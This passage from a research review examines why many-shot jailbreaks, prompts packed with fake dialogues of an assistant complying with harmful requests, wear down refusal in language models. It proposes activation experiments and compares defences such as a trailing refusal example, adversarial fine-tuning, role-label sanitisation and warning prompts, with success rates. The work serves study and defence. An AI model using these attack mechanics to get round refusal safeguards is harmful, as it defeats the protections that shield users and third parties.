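Researchers could look for a compliance vector by adapting the method of Todd and colleagues. Shuffling the answers would not produce an uninformative prompt, because every answer would still show the assistant complying. The baseline prompt should instead mix complied-with and refused requests at random, so that the examples set no consistent pattern. Because harmful answers are long, the experiment should also score log-odds rather than the probability of one token. With $g$ for the log-odds that the model complies, the score of a head $j$ becomes

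$$\text{score}(j) = g\big(\tilde p \mid a_j := \bar a_j^{\,H}\big) - g(\tilde p)$$

where $\tilde p$ is a mixed prompt and $\bar a_j^{\,H}$ is the head's average output after many harmful examples. Summing the averages of the top heads gives a vector $v_H$. The demonstrated answers should open in different ways, so that the score does not reward copying. Researchers could check their choice of heads with the method in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), which looks for heads whose output on a task differs most from their usual average.

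On its own, $v_H$ would also reflect the question-and-answer format, the length of the prompt and the fact that the assistant answered. A matched control would remove these. Dai and Patel had a model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with similar sentence structure, which is close to what the control needs. Taking the same heads' average outputs after equally long prompts of this kind gives $v_B$, and the vector to test is

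$$\Delta = v_H - v_B$$

This difference still reflects the harmful subject matter, which might promote refusal on its own. A second control that pairs the same harmful requests with refusals would isolate the effect of the demonstrated compliance.

The test is to add $\Delta$ to a short prompt that contains only a harmful request. If compliance rises well above its usual level and approaches that of the full many-shot prompt, the examples have formed a transferable representation, and the effect does not require a long context. Random vectors of the same length should not have this effect. In the Gemma experiment on sequence rules, random vectors cut accuracy to 0.5%, so disturbing the model was not enough to help it follow the rule. With $\Delta$ added, the model should still answer harmless questions coherently.

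The overlap with the refusal direction $\hat r$ would show how the vector works. One can split it into a part along that direction and a remainder:

$$\Delta = (\hat r \cdot \Delta)\,\hat r + \Delta_\perp$$

If only the first part increases compliance, the examples work by lowering the refusal component. If the remainder does so as well, it may represent a behaviour that overrides refusal. But it could also lower the refusal component indirectly, in later layers. To rule that out, researchers could borrow a method from *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), which resets only the refusal component and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

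$$h' = h + (\alpha_0 - \hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a given layer and $\alpha_0$ is its refusal component before the vector is added. If the model still complied when this component was kept at $\alpha_0$ in every later layer, the learned behaviour would be overriding an intact refusal signal.

Researchers should measure both the harmfulness and refusal signals before the model begins its answer. Chua and colleagues found that in two types of successful jailbreak, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to stop it. Strong signals during the answer therefore don't show that the signals were strong before it began.

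The refusal direction may not keep its meaning after a hundred examples. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a fixed direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait differently under different personas. Researchers should therefore extract the refusal direction again after a series of harmful examples and after an equally long series of harmless ones, and check that adding it still causes refusal.

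The reverse experiment would test whether many-shot jailbreaks depend on the vector. In a prompt with 128 harmful examples, researchers could replace the selected heads' outputs with their average outputs after harmless examples. If this restored refusal, but the same replacement in random heads from the same layers did not, the attack would depend on the selected heads. Researchers could then run harmless tasks with those heads switched off to test whether developers could suppress the attack without damaging ordinary in-context learning.

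Failing to find a vector would be harder to interpret, because the examples might act through several vectors, or through attention to individual examples while the model writes its answer. Adding the vector at every token of the answer would be a fairer test than adding it once. Researchers could also try extracting a vector from a plain instruction to comply, since *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the method from examples to other kinds of prompt. If researchers found a working vector for the instruction but not for the examples, the two would probably rely on different mechanisms.

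## Many examples as temporary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmful questions and answers can remove its refusals. A many-shot jailbreak puts the same kind of data in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Some researchers think that a transformer reading these examples carries out something like a brief training run, whose effects disappear when the conversation ends. If this version of the learning explanation is right, examples in a prompt should move a model's activations in the same direction as training on them would.

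### How attention can carry out a training step

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that, in a simple case, an attention layer can produce the same result without changing any weights.

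Suppose a linear model predicts $y$ from $x$ as $Wx$ and starts with weights $W_0$. One step of gradient descent on $N$ examples, with step size $\eta$, changes its prediction for a new input $x$ to

$$W_0x + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - W_0x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

Each example contributes its current error, weighted by the dot product of its input with the new one. Attention without softmax also sums values weighted by dot products, so a layer that uses the errors as its values gives the same prediction. For example, with $W_0 = 0$, $\eta = 1$ and two examples of the rule $y = 2x$, $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, the prediction for $x = 3$ moves from 0 to 6, the correct answer.

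When von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer of this kind on regression problems, it performed identically to one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched their construction. In this scheme, each further layer adds a step and the examples supply the data for each step, so a longer prompt improves the gradient estimate without adding steps. The layers had no softmax, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

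### Rewriting a prompt as a change in weights

A second line of theory covers ordinary transformers. In each layer, attention passes its output to the MLP, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output at some token without the prompt, and $a_C$ the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, point out that the MLP would compute the same thing without the prompt if its weights changed by

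$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. This is the smallest change that works, and it has rank one, meaning that it affects the layer's response to only one input direction. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to the designs used in Gemma and Llama models.

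The result is exact, but it follows mostly from algebra. It holds for any prompt, even one without examples, and for a network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues also write the sequence of weight changes as gradient descent, but acknowledge that this works for any sequence of additive changes. The required change also differs from token to token, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to all inputs. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many other changes would have the same effect. A hundred examples of refusal would have an equivalent weight change too, so the equivalence alone cannot explain why examples of compliance undo refusal.

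Dherin and colleagues took a transformer trained on regression problems and compared the weight changes equivalent to its prompt with those from fine-tuning it on the same examples. Both sets of changes pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at similar rates. Each additional example in the prompt changed the equivalent weights less than the one before, with the changes approaching zero.

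### Whether language models learn this way

The evidence from real language models is much less favourable. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, note that the linear-attention construction requires some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, which is far from true of LLaMA-7B. It also requires a factor of $\eta/N$ in the weights, where $N$ is the number of examples, but a trained model's weights are fixed and cannot depend on how many examples the user supplies.

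Shen and colleagues then gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a classification task, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the model's ten most likely next tokens under the two methods. The two sets of tokens matched less closely than those from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Order is also a problem for the theory because it affects language models' predictions but not the result of gradient descent on a whole batch. Even training on one example at a time was less sensitive to order than prompting.

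Some earlier evidence for the theory came from comparing how examples and fine-tuning change the output of attention layers. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, using cosine similarity. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.17 on five tasks, and an untrained network scored at least as high on four of them. An untrained network cannot learn from examples, so similarity at this level is weak evidence of learning. On a second measure, based on attention patterns, the trained model did better on three of the five tasks.

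Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use information only from the layers before it, whereas gradient descent adjusts a layer using errors passed back from later ones. When they trained each layer separately, without errors from later layers, the average similarity across six tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

Prompting and fine-tuning can also reach similar accuracy in different ways. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found that the two produced very different internal structures on the same question-answering task. Berczi and colleagues found that lists of German cities or bird names, which change a model's persona through fine-tuning, had almost no such effect in a prompt. So language models probably do not literally carry out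 gradient descent on themselves. Harmful examples might still push activations in roughly the direction that fine-tuning would, a weaker claim that researchers can test directly.

### A harmful request moves towards the harmless ones

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* applies this theory to many-shot jailbreaks. The researchers placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at the final token. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which activations for standalone harmful and harmless prompts vary most, then plotted the many-shot activations on those axes.

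In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations were in the harmful region with one example and moved closer to the harmless region with each increase in the number of examples. With 16 examples, the whole cluster was on the harmless side. The researchers interpret this as an accumulating effect of malicious fine-tuning inside the forward pass.

Their formula describes how the activation $Z(x)$ of a request $x$ would change if the weights $\theta$ took one small training step on the $N$ harmful examples:

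$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the $i$-th harmful answer. Its gradient gives the weight change for that example, and $\nabla_\theta Z(x)$ converts a weight change into a change in the activation. The approximation is first-order, so it ignores terms in $\eta^2$ and higher.

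The formula comes from *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026), which uses it only as a method for steering a model. *COLD-Steer* estimates the effect of a training step from real gradients, then adds the resulting shift to the model's activations. Applying the formula to a many-shot jailbreak also requires assuming that reading the examples has the same effect as training on them. The jailbreak paper describes this as proved, but the derivation assumes it.

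Even with that assumption, the formula does not predict the drift. It averages over the examples, so the expected shift is the same for 1 example as for 16. More examples should make the cluster tighter without moving its centre, as in the toy model where one attention head averages all the shots. Using a sum instead, as the paper's equation for explicit fine-tuning does, would make the shift grow. But the shift would be 256 times as large with 256 examples as with one, and an approximation that holds only for small steps would soon fail.

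A drift can grow with the number of shots without any gradients. In the earlier example of a head that divides its attention between the start token and the shots, the shots' share was $n/(n+20)$. That share would rise from 5% with one shot to 9%, 17%, 29% and 44% with 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. If the shots wrote a constant vector into the residual stream, this rise alone would move the activation steadily in one direction.

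The paper also calls the drift near-linear, but it reports no distances. Because the number of examples doubles each time, evenly spaced clusters would mean that the shift grows with the logarithm of $N$. If the shift were proportional to $N$, each gap would be twice the previous one. Measuring the distances would therefore be a simple way to check any formula for the drift.

### What the drift leaves open

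A two-dimensional plot cannot show that the activations moved along the refusal direction. Principal component analysis picks out whatever varies most between the prompts, which could include topic or style as well as harm. The plot also hides any movement outside its plane. If the shift had a cosine of 0.1 with one axis and 0 with the other, the plot would show an orderly drift while leaving out 99% of the shift's squared length.

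Axes fitted to isolated prompts may also not keep their meaning deep in a conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* reports that harmfulness directions taken from single prompts are often misaligned with those at the end of a multi-turn attack. With directions fitted to the attacks themselves, harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as they progressed. Two of the paper's three models were the same Llama and Qwen models, so a request that appears to have joined the harmless cluster may still carry a strong harmfulness signal.

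Another reason for caution is that crossing the boundary in the plot is evidently not enough to make the model answer. With 16 examples, every activation in the plot was on the harmless side, yet in the paper's tests Qwen2.5-7B complied with only 22% of harmful requests even with 32 examples.

The most serious gap is the lack of a control with harmless examples of equal length, so the drift could come from the prompt's length, its question-and-answer format or the harmful compliance. The format was also unusually uniform, with every harmful question opening with the same phrase and every answer written as a bulleted list. The multi-turn study includes a suitable control of this kind, in which it also places each request after harmless filler turns that match a real attack in number and length.

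Two other results suggest that at least some of the drift is not specific to harmful demonstrations followed by harmful requests. Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026), in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, found that the same harmful history moved harmless requests in much the same direction as harmful ones. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a similar move towards the harmless region during Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually from innocuous questions. The researchers suggest that the model stays in that region because no single turn is explicitly harmful, whereas a prompt full of explicit harm is nearly the opposite case.

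Dilution would also produce the drift, because an activation that loses its refusal component, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, moves towards the harmless cluster whatever caused the loss. Sixteen examples would be enough for dilution to matter under the attention scores assumed earlier for a many-shot prompt, since the final request's share of attention would fall from 47% with one example to 5% with 16. The earlier harmful requests might keep the refusal component high, but the plot doesn't show whether they do.

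### One refusal example as a defence

The researchers used their theory to design a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example after the user's request. In the example, an assistant briefly refuses a harmful question. They reason that if harmful examples act as harmful training, a refusal should act as a training step in the opposite direction. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

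| Model | Many-shot | Many-shot with SafeEnd | Crescendo | Crescendo with SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

On AdvBench, SafeEnd likewise cut the success rate of many-shot attacks to between 3.8% and 4.5% on all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate never exceeded 4.2% as prompts grew from 32 to 256 harmful examples.

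The effect on ordinary use was small. Across seven benchmarks of reasoning, conversation and long-document tasks, no model lost more than 0.7 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. On Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. The added text took about 0.05 seconds to process.

These are impressive results, but they do not confirm the theory behind the defence. The paper represents the effect of SafeEnd as a second shift in the activation of the request:

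$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

This cannot be right for the request's own tokens, because later text cannot change their activations. SafeEnd can affect only later positions, including those where the answer begins. The researchers did not measure activations with the defence in place, so they have no evidence that it reverses the drift.

The averaging formula also makes it hard to see how one refusal could outweigh hundreds of harmful examples. The refusal's gradient would have to be 32 times as large as the average harmful one to cancel their combined effect in a 32-shot prompt, and 256 times as large in a 256-shot prompt. The researchers argue that refusals produce unusually large and concentrated gradients, citing *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which found that the gradient from a single refusal example closely matches the gradient from a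 whole safety dataset. But that study measured gradients during actual fine-tuning, and a similar direction does not imply a gradient hundreds of times larger.

The position of the refusal example strongly affects the attack's success, whereas the formula uses an average, which is the same in any order. With the refusal example at the start of the prompt, many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B still succeeded 58.0% of the time on HarmBench. Success fell to 42.5% when it was in the middle of the harmful examples, and to 4.2% when it was at the end. This result fits better with Dai and Patel's finding that later examples have much more influence, or with a model that mainly follows the most recent assistant turn.

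Simple copying is not a complete explanation, because models with SafeEnd still answered mathematics questions almost as well as before. They apparently refuse only when the request itself is harmful. If they can still make this distinction after hundreds of harmful examples, the drift must not have erased the information about harm. The tests of ordinary use do not show whether they can, because nothing suggests that those tests included harmful examples in the prompt. Researchers could find out by placing harmless requests after 128 harmful examples and adding SafeEnd. If the model answered these but refused harmful requests in the same position, it must still have recognized the harmful requests as harmful, despite what the plot suggests.

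The success of SafeEnd shows that a model can still refuse after a long harmful context, but it does not rule out dilution either. A refusal just before the answer could supply a fresh refusal signal whether the original one had faded with length or been overridden by a learned behaviour.

### Comparing a prompt with a real training step

The fine-tuning view deserves a more direct test, and for open models it would not be difficult. Researchers could measure two shifts in the activation of the same harmful request, one from putting $N$ harmful examples before it and one from training a copy of the model on those examples:

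$$d_N = Z(x \mid \text{examples};\,\theta) - Z(x;\,\theta), \qquad t_N = Z(x;\,\theta_N) - Z(x;\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta_N$ are the weights after training. If the prompt acts like training, $d_N$ and $t_N$ should have a high cosine similarity. Any question-and-answer prompt might produce some similarity, so the researchers should first subtract the corresponding shifts for harmless examples of equal length. They should also repeat the comparison with the same harmful requests followed by refusals, which should reverse much of both shifts. An untrained network would provide the baseline that Deutch and colleagues found missing from earlier work.

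Researchers could compare the sizes of the shifts as well as their directions. Training for one step on the average loss, one step on the total loss, or one step per example would give three different curves as $N$ grows, each of which could be checked against the measured drift. Researchers could then remove the part of $d_N$ along $t_N$ and see whether the model refuses again. If it did, and removing an equally large part in a random direction did not restore refusals, the jailbreak would depend on the same change that fine-tuning makes.

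If examples act like fine-tuning, they should also lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal nearly intact, as it was in the fine-tuned models that Zhao and colleagues studied. The plot of the reported drift into the harmless region cannot separate the two signals, because the harmful prompts used to fit its axes were presumably also prompts that the models refused. The drift seems to suggest that both signals fall, but a fall in the refusal signal alone could also produce it.

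## What defences reveal about the cause

A defence against many-shot jailbreaking also tests why the attack works, because it changes some parts of the attack but not others. For example, changing the speaker labels hardly affects a prompt's length, so if new labels stop an attack, length alone did not make it work. Training experiments show whether training can change only the intercept of the power law (its starting point) or also its slope (the effect of each additional example).

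### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while a model went through ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They measured insults during both stages and deceptive answers during reinforcement learning. In each case the intercept rose and the slope did not fall, so harmful answers started out less likely, but additional examples kept making them more likely.

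This is consistent with both explanations. If the model learns from the examples, safety training lowers the prior probability that the assistant complies, but each example still provides the same evidence that it does. Training could also strengthen a safety signal that a long prompt still dilutes, if length is what weakens refusal.

Some of the rise in the intercept may come from changes unrelated to refusal. Reinforcement learning changes a model's writing style, which lowers the probability it assigns to the exact wording of answers written in advance. It can also make the model's probabilities more extreme. Anil and colleagues tested for this second effect by flattening the probabilities with a higher sampling temperature, but even the best setting lowered the intercept by much less than training had raised it. The change in style could still explain some of the rise.

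Arora and colleagues suggest that safety training may leave a model's knowledge of bad behaviour intact because the training is so brief compared with pretraining. In their experiments with small models, the prior shifted abruptly once the fine-tuning data passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. With enough fine-tuning, the models also got worse at predicting the sources it was meant to suppress. Much longer safety training might therefore reduce the slope as well, though two attempts to train models against the attack itself suggest that the amount of data is not what matters most.

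### Training against the attack itself

In the first attempt, Anil and colleagues trained a model on many-shot prompts of eight types. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, but the final answer was always harmless, so the model learned to answer harmlessly whatever the examples showed. The training prompts contained 1 to 10 shots, and the tests used up to 30. The table shows how additional examples affected the model after training on about a billion tokens.

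| Questions in the examples | Answers in the examples | Answer measured | Effect of more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Almost none |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | Almost none |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | About as large as before training |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | About as large as before training |

The second row comes close to a control for length. Like the attack, these prompts contain a series of harmful requests, but the assistant responds harmlessly each time. If longer prompts weakened refusal regardless of the examples, a harmless answer to the final request should have become less likely as the number of shots increased, but it did not. However, the harmless examples could have offset an effect of length, and 30 shots is a fairly short attack.

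After training, the model gave harmless answers even without examples, so examples could make those answers only slightly more likely. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% lowers the negative log-likelihood by only 0.009. The flat results for harmless answers therefore don't mean that the model had stopped learning from examples, and the learning explanation predicts both halves of the table.

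Dilution also predicts that the protection from training should fade as the prompt grows. Suppose training adds $r$ to the refusal side of the log-odds at one shot, through heads that attend to the final request. If the request's share of attention after $n$ shots is $A_n$, the added protection becomes

$$r_n = r\,\frac{A_n}{A_1}$$

Under the attention scores assumed earlier, the share falls from 47% at one shot to 10% at 8, which would remove almost four-fifths of the protection. The trained model's slope should therefore be steeper, as its curve approaches the original one. If the examples are instead evidence that must overcome a lower prior, $r$ is the same at every length. Anil and colleagues found that the slope hardly changed, which fits in-context learning better, although training on 10-shot prompts could have compensated for some dilution.

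Reinforcement learning gave the same result. Anil and colleagues took a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced its usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 shots, so that training penalised harmful answers. The intercept rose and the slope stayed the same. Changing the proportion of these prompts in the training mix made no qualitative difference.

These results measure the likelihood of long, prewritten answers (with totals of about 250 to 330 for harmful requests), so an unchanged slope could partly reflect the examples' writing style.

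The same large totals make it hard to tell whether training raised $C$, which only delays the attack, or the floor $K$, which could block it permanently. Suppose the negative log-likelihood falls from 290 at one shot to 260 at 30. Multiplying both values by 1.07 to represent a higher $C$ gives about 310 and 278, while adding 20 to represent a higher $K$ gives 310 and 280. Anil and colleagues saw no significant shift in $K$, but they could easily have missed one over 30 shots.

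### Cutting the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery did reduce the slope, using about 4,000 training examples. Each example was limited to 8,192 tokens, so the examples totalled at most about 33 million tokens, a small fraction of what Anil and colleagues used.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of normal conversations, number-sequence tasks that require in-context learning, and many-shot attacks that end in an appropriate answer. The attacks drawn from a collection of harmful requests had 8 to 49 shots, and those drawn from a collection of insults had 8 to 65. Half of the attacks used the standard role labels, and the other half placed the whole fake conversation inside the user's message, with made-up labels.

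The made-up labels simulate a second defence, *input sanitisation*, in which the company hosting a model strips real role labels from user input, so an attacker has to invent replacements. The table shows how often the model gave inappropriate answers at the maximum number of shots (28 for the third collection and 48 for the others), averaged over two judges.

| Final requests | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
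|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, collection used in training | 45.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Harmful, second collection | 29.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Harmful, third collection | 21.5% | 0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The sanitisation results are hard to explain by length. Changing the labels leaves the harmful text in place and barely alters the number of tokens, so if dilution were the cause, the attack should have worked about as well as before. Instead, it almost stopped working on harmful requests. In-context learning would produce this result if the model needs the labels to recognise the text as an assistant's behaviour.

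Sanitisation also merges dozens of turns into a single user message, which would matter if turn boundaries weaken refusal. It may protect larger models less if Llama-3.1-8B is too weak to interpret the new labels.

Fine-tuning changed the slope as well as the success rate. In the next table, a positive number means that harmful answers became more likely with more shots.

| Final requests | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
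|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, collection used in training | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Harmful, second collection | 0.003 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| Harmful, third collection | 0.007 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Insults | 0.013 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Sanitisation alone made the slopes shallower for harmful requests, but not for insults. For each collection, the intercepts under the three defences differed by at most 0.05 on the logarithmic scale. Adding fine-tuning to sanitisation therefore mainly reduced the slope, whereas Anil and colleagues' training mainly raised the intercept.

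Oddly, the slope stayed clearly positive only for a collection that the model had seen in training. Since the fine-tuned model gave inappropriate answers to only 2% of those requests, the remaining slope may reflect writing style. Ackerman and Panickssery calculate that if the trend continued, the attack would start to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, but Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so it should be possible to test the prediction. The calculation also assumes that the attack would start to work on the fine-tuned model at the same likelihood as on the original.

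### Why the two training results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up labels in their training data, and say that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Their study also differs from that of Anil and colleagues in model size and the lengths tested. Ackerman and Panickssery never tested more shots than they had trained on, while Anil and colleagues tested up to three times as many.

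The Bayesian account suggests how such training could reduce the slope. A prompt full of harmful compliance might mean that the assistant complies, or that a user has written a fake conversation and the real assistant should refuse. With $\rho_{\text{comply}}$ and $\rho_{\text{fake}}$ for the prior probabilities of these two possibilities,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{complying} \mid n)}{P(\text{fake} \mid n)} = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{comply}}}{\rho_{\text{fake}}} + n\log\frac{P(\text{example} \mid \text{complying})}{P(\text{example} \mid \text{fake})}$$

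If both possibilities predict the examples equally well, the last term is zero, so more examples don't help the attacker. Ordinary safety training might change only the prior, while training on fake conversations could teach the model to recognise them.

A side experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery fits this idea. They also trained the model to predict the fake assistant's answers, which should raise $P(\text{example} \mid \text{fake})$, and this flattened the slopes remarkably well. They abandoned the method because the model might have learned the harmful behaviour itself. However, the idea does not explain why Anil and colleagues' training failed to reduce the slope, since their training data also followed harmful examples with harmless final answers. Training the same model separately on each dataset would show whether the data or the model made the difference.

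Dilution could explain the flatter slope if fine-tuning made the relevant heads attend more strongly to the final request. Neither study measured attention, so this remains possible.

### What happened to ordinary in-context learning

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether fine-tuning had damaged in-context learning in general. The model saw sequences of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by 16 labels reading "even" or "odd", and had to work out the rule without instructions. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original.

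The fine-tuned model also kept its other abilities. It scored 7.73 on a ten-point conversation benchmark, compared with 7.85 for the original, and it refused fewer harmless requests. In long ordinary conversations, however, judges preferred the original model's answers 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18–23%. The difference seems mainly stylistic, since the fine-tuned model used fewer lists and explained less.

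Developers can greatly reduce the effect of harmful examples without an obvious loss of in-context learning. That counts against the strong claim that jailbreaks and harmless tasks share a mechanism so completely that weakening one must weaken the other. It does not show that they use separate circuits, because the same attention heads might process both kinds of example, with training changing only whether the model acts on the harmful ones. Dai and Patel found something similar when models copied an opening string from the examples into their refusals.

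The test of in-context learning was also narrow. It used one task, which resembles the number sequences in the training data, and did not check whether the model can still pick up a tone or persona from earlier assistant turns. A developer might want to keep that ability, which is closer to what the attack exploits.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to defend the model by adding directions to its activations, including ones that distinguish user text from assistant text. These interventions either had no useful effect or disrupted both the jailbreak and normal in-context processing. This suggests that the two share some mechanisms, but the evidence is slight because a strong enough disturbance would damage almost any ability.

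### Later training defences

Later studies rarely report how a training defence changes the curve of attack success against number of shots. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* compares MTSA and MUSE, two methods that train models on multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, MTSA cut the success of many-shot attacks on HarmBench from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE cut it to 25.0%. MUSE also raised refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one test. The drop in attack success is consistent with both dilution and in-context learning, and results at only one number of shots can't show whether the slope changed. Meta reports that its training neutralised 256-shot attacks on Llama 3, but that doesn't show whether the slope changed either.

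*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) does examine scaling, but for strings of optimised text added to the end of a request. The researchers trained models against strings of up to 50 tokens and then attacked them with strings of other lengths. When training and testing used the same attack method, success increased with the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

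where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the strings in tokens. If the ratio alone determined success, doubling the training length would offset a fourfold increase in the length of the attack. With two other attack methods, the relationship held only for some models.

Safety training can therefore carry over to longer attacks. The added text in these attacks does not demonstrate compliance, so the in-context learning explanation gives no reason to expect it to strengthen the attack as added examples do. This carry-over contrasts with the unchanged slope that Anil and colleagues found after training on 10 shots. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the strings are so short that dilution would have little effect on them either.

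### Early refusals and late warnings

Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that change only the prompt. One places 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attack. The other places a warning paragraph before the attack and a one-sentence reminder after the final request. With 205 harmful examples, the refusals reduced attack success from 61% to 54%, while the warnings reduced it to 2%. (The paper's main text says that these were deception requests, but its appendix says that they came from all categories. The appendix is probably right, because undefended success at 205 shots averaged 59% across the four categories and was 73% for deception.)

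Both explanations predict that the early refusals would have little effect. They make up less than a tenth of the examples, so they would receive a small share of attention and supply little evidence. If each refusal cancelled one harmful example, the prompt would act like one with 185 shots, and interpolating between the earlier success rates gives a drop of about 3 points. The observed drop of 7 points is not clearly different from this, given 256 test questions.

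The warnings are harder to explain. They are much shorter than 20 questions and refusals, so if attention depended only on the amount of text, dilution should have made them even less effective. They also contain no examples to learn from. But the opening paragraph cautions that the question may be a trick, which could change what the model infers by making a fake conversation a more plausible explanation for the examples.

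Position might explain the difference between the two defences, because only the warnings include text right before the answer. SafeEnd's single refusal example likewise worked far better after the request than at the start of the prompt. In the same tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an existing defence that inserts ten refusal examples still left attack success at 55.0%.

The content of a defence may matter too, since a warning tells the model to consider whether a request is harmful, whereas a refusal only shows it declining other requests. To separate the effects of content and position, researchers would need to test the opening warning alone, the final reminder alone, and the 20 refusals placed after the request. They should also test harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score just as well against attacks. Anil and colleagues left the trade-off between blocking attacks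 and answering harmless requests for future work.

A strong effect of position does not favour either explanation, because neither predicts one in its simplest form. If an attention head scores a passage the same wherever it appears, the passage's share of attention depends on what else is in the text but not on the order. A Bayesian tally of examples doesn't depend on order either. To account for the effect, both explanations need the added assumption that recent text counts for more.

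The effect of letting a model reason before it answers is similarly hard to interpret. In the arithmetic experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, enough reasoning defeated the attack, even though it added text between the instruction to ignore the wrong examples and the final answer. If length alone weakened the instruction, more reasoning should have made the attack stronger. The improvement is consistent with the learning explanation, because reasoning lets the model work out the sum instead of continuing the pattern. But a model that reasons can also restate the instruction just before it answers, where the instruction would have the same advantage of position as a final reminder.
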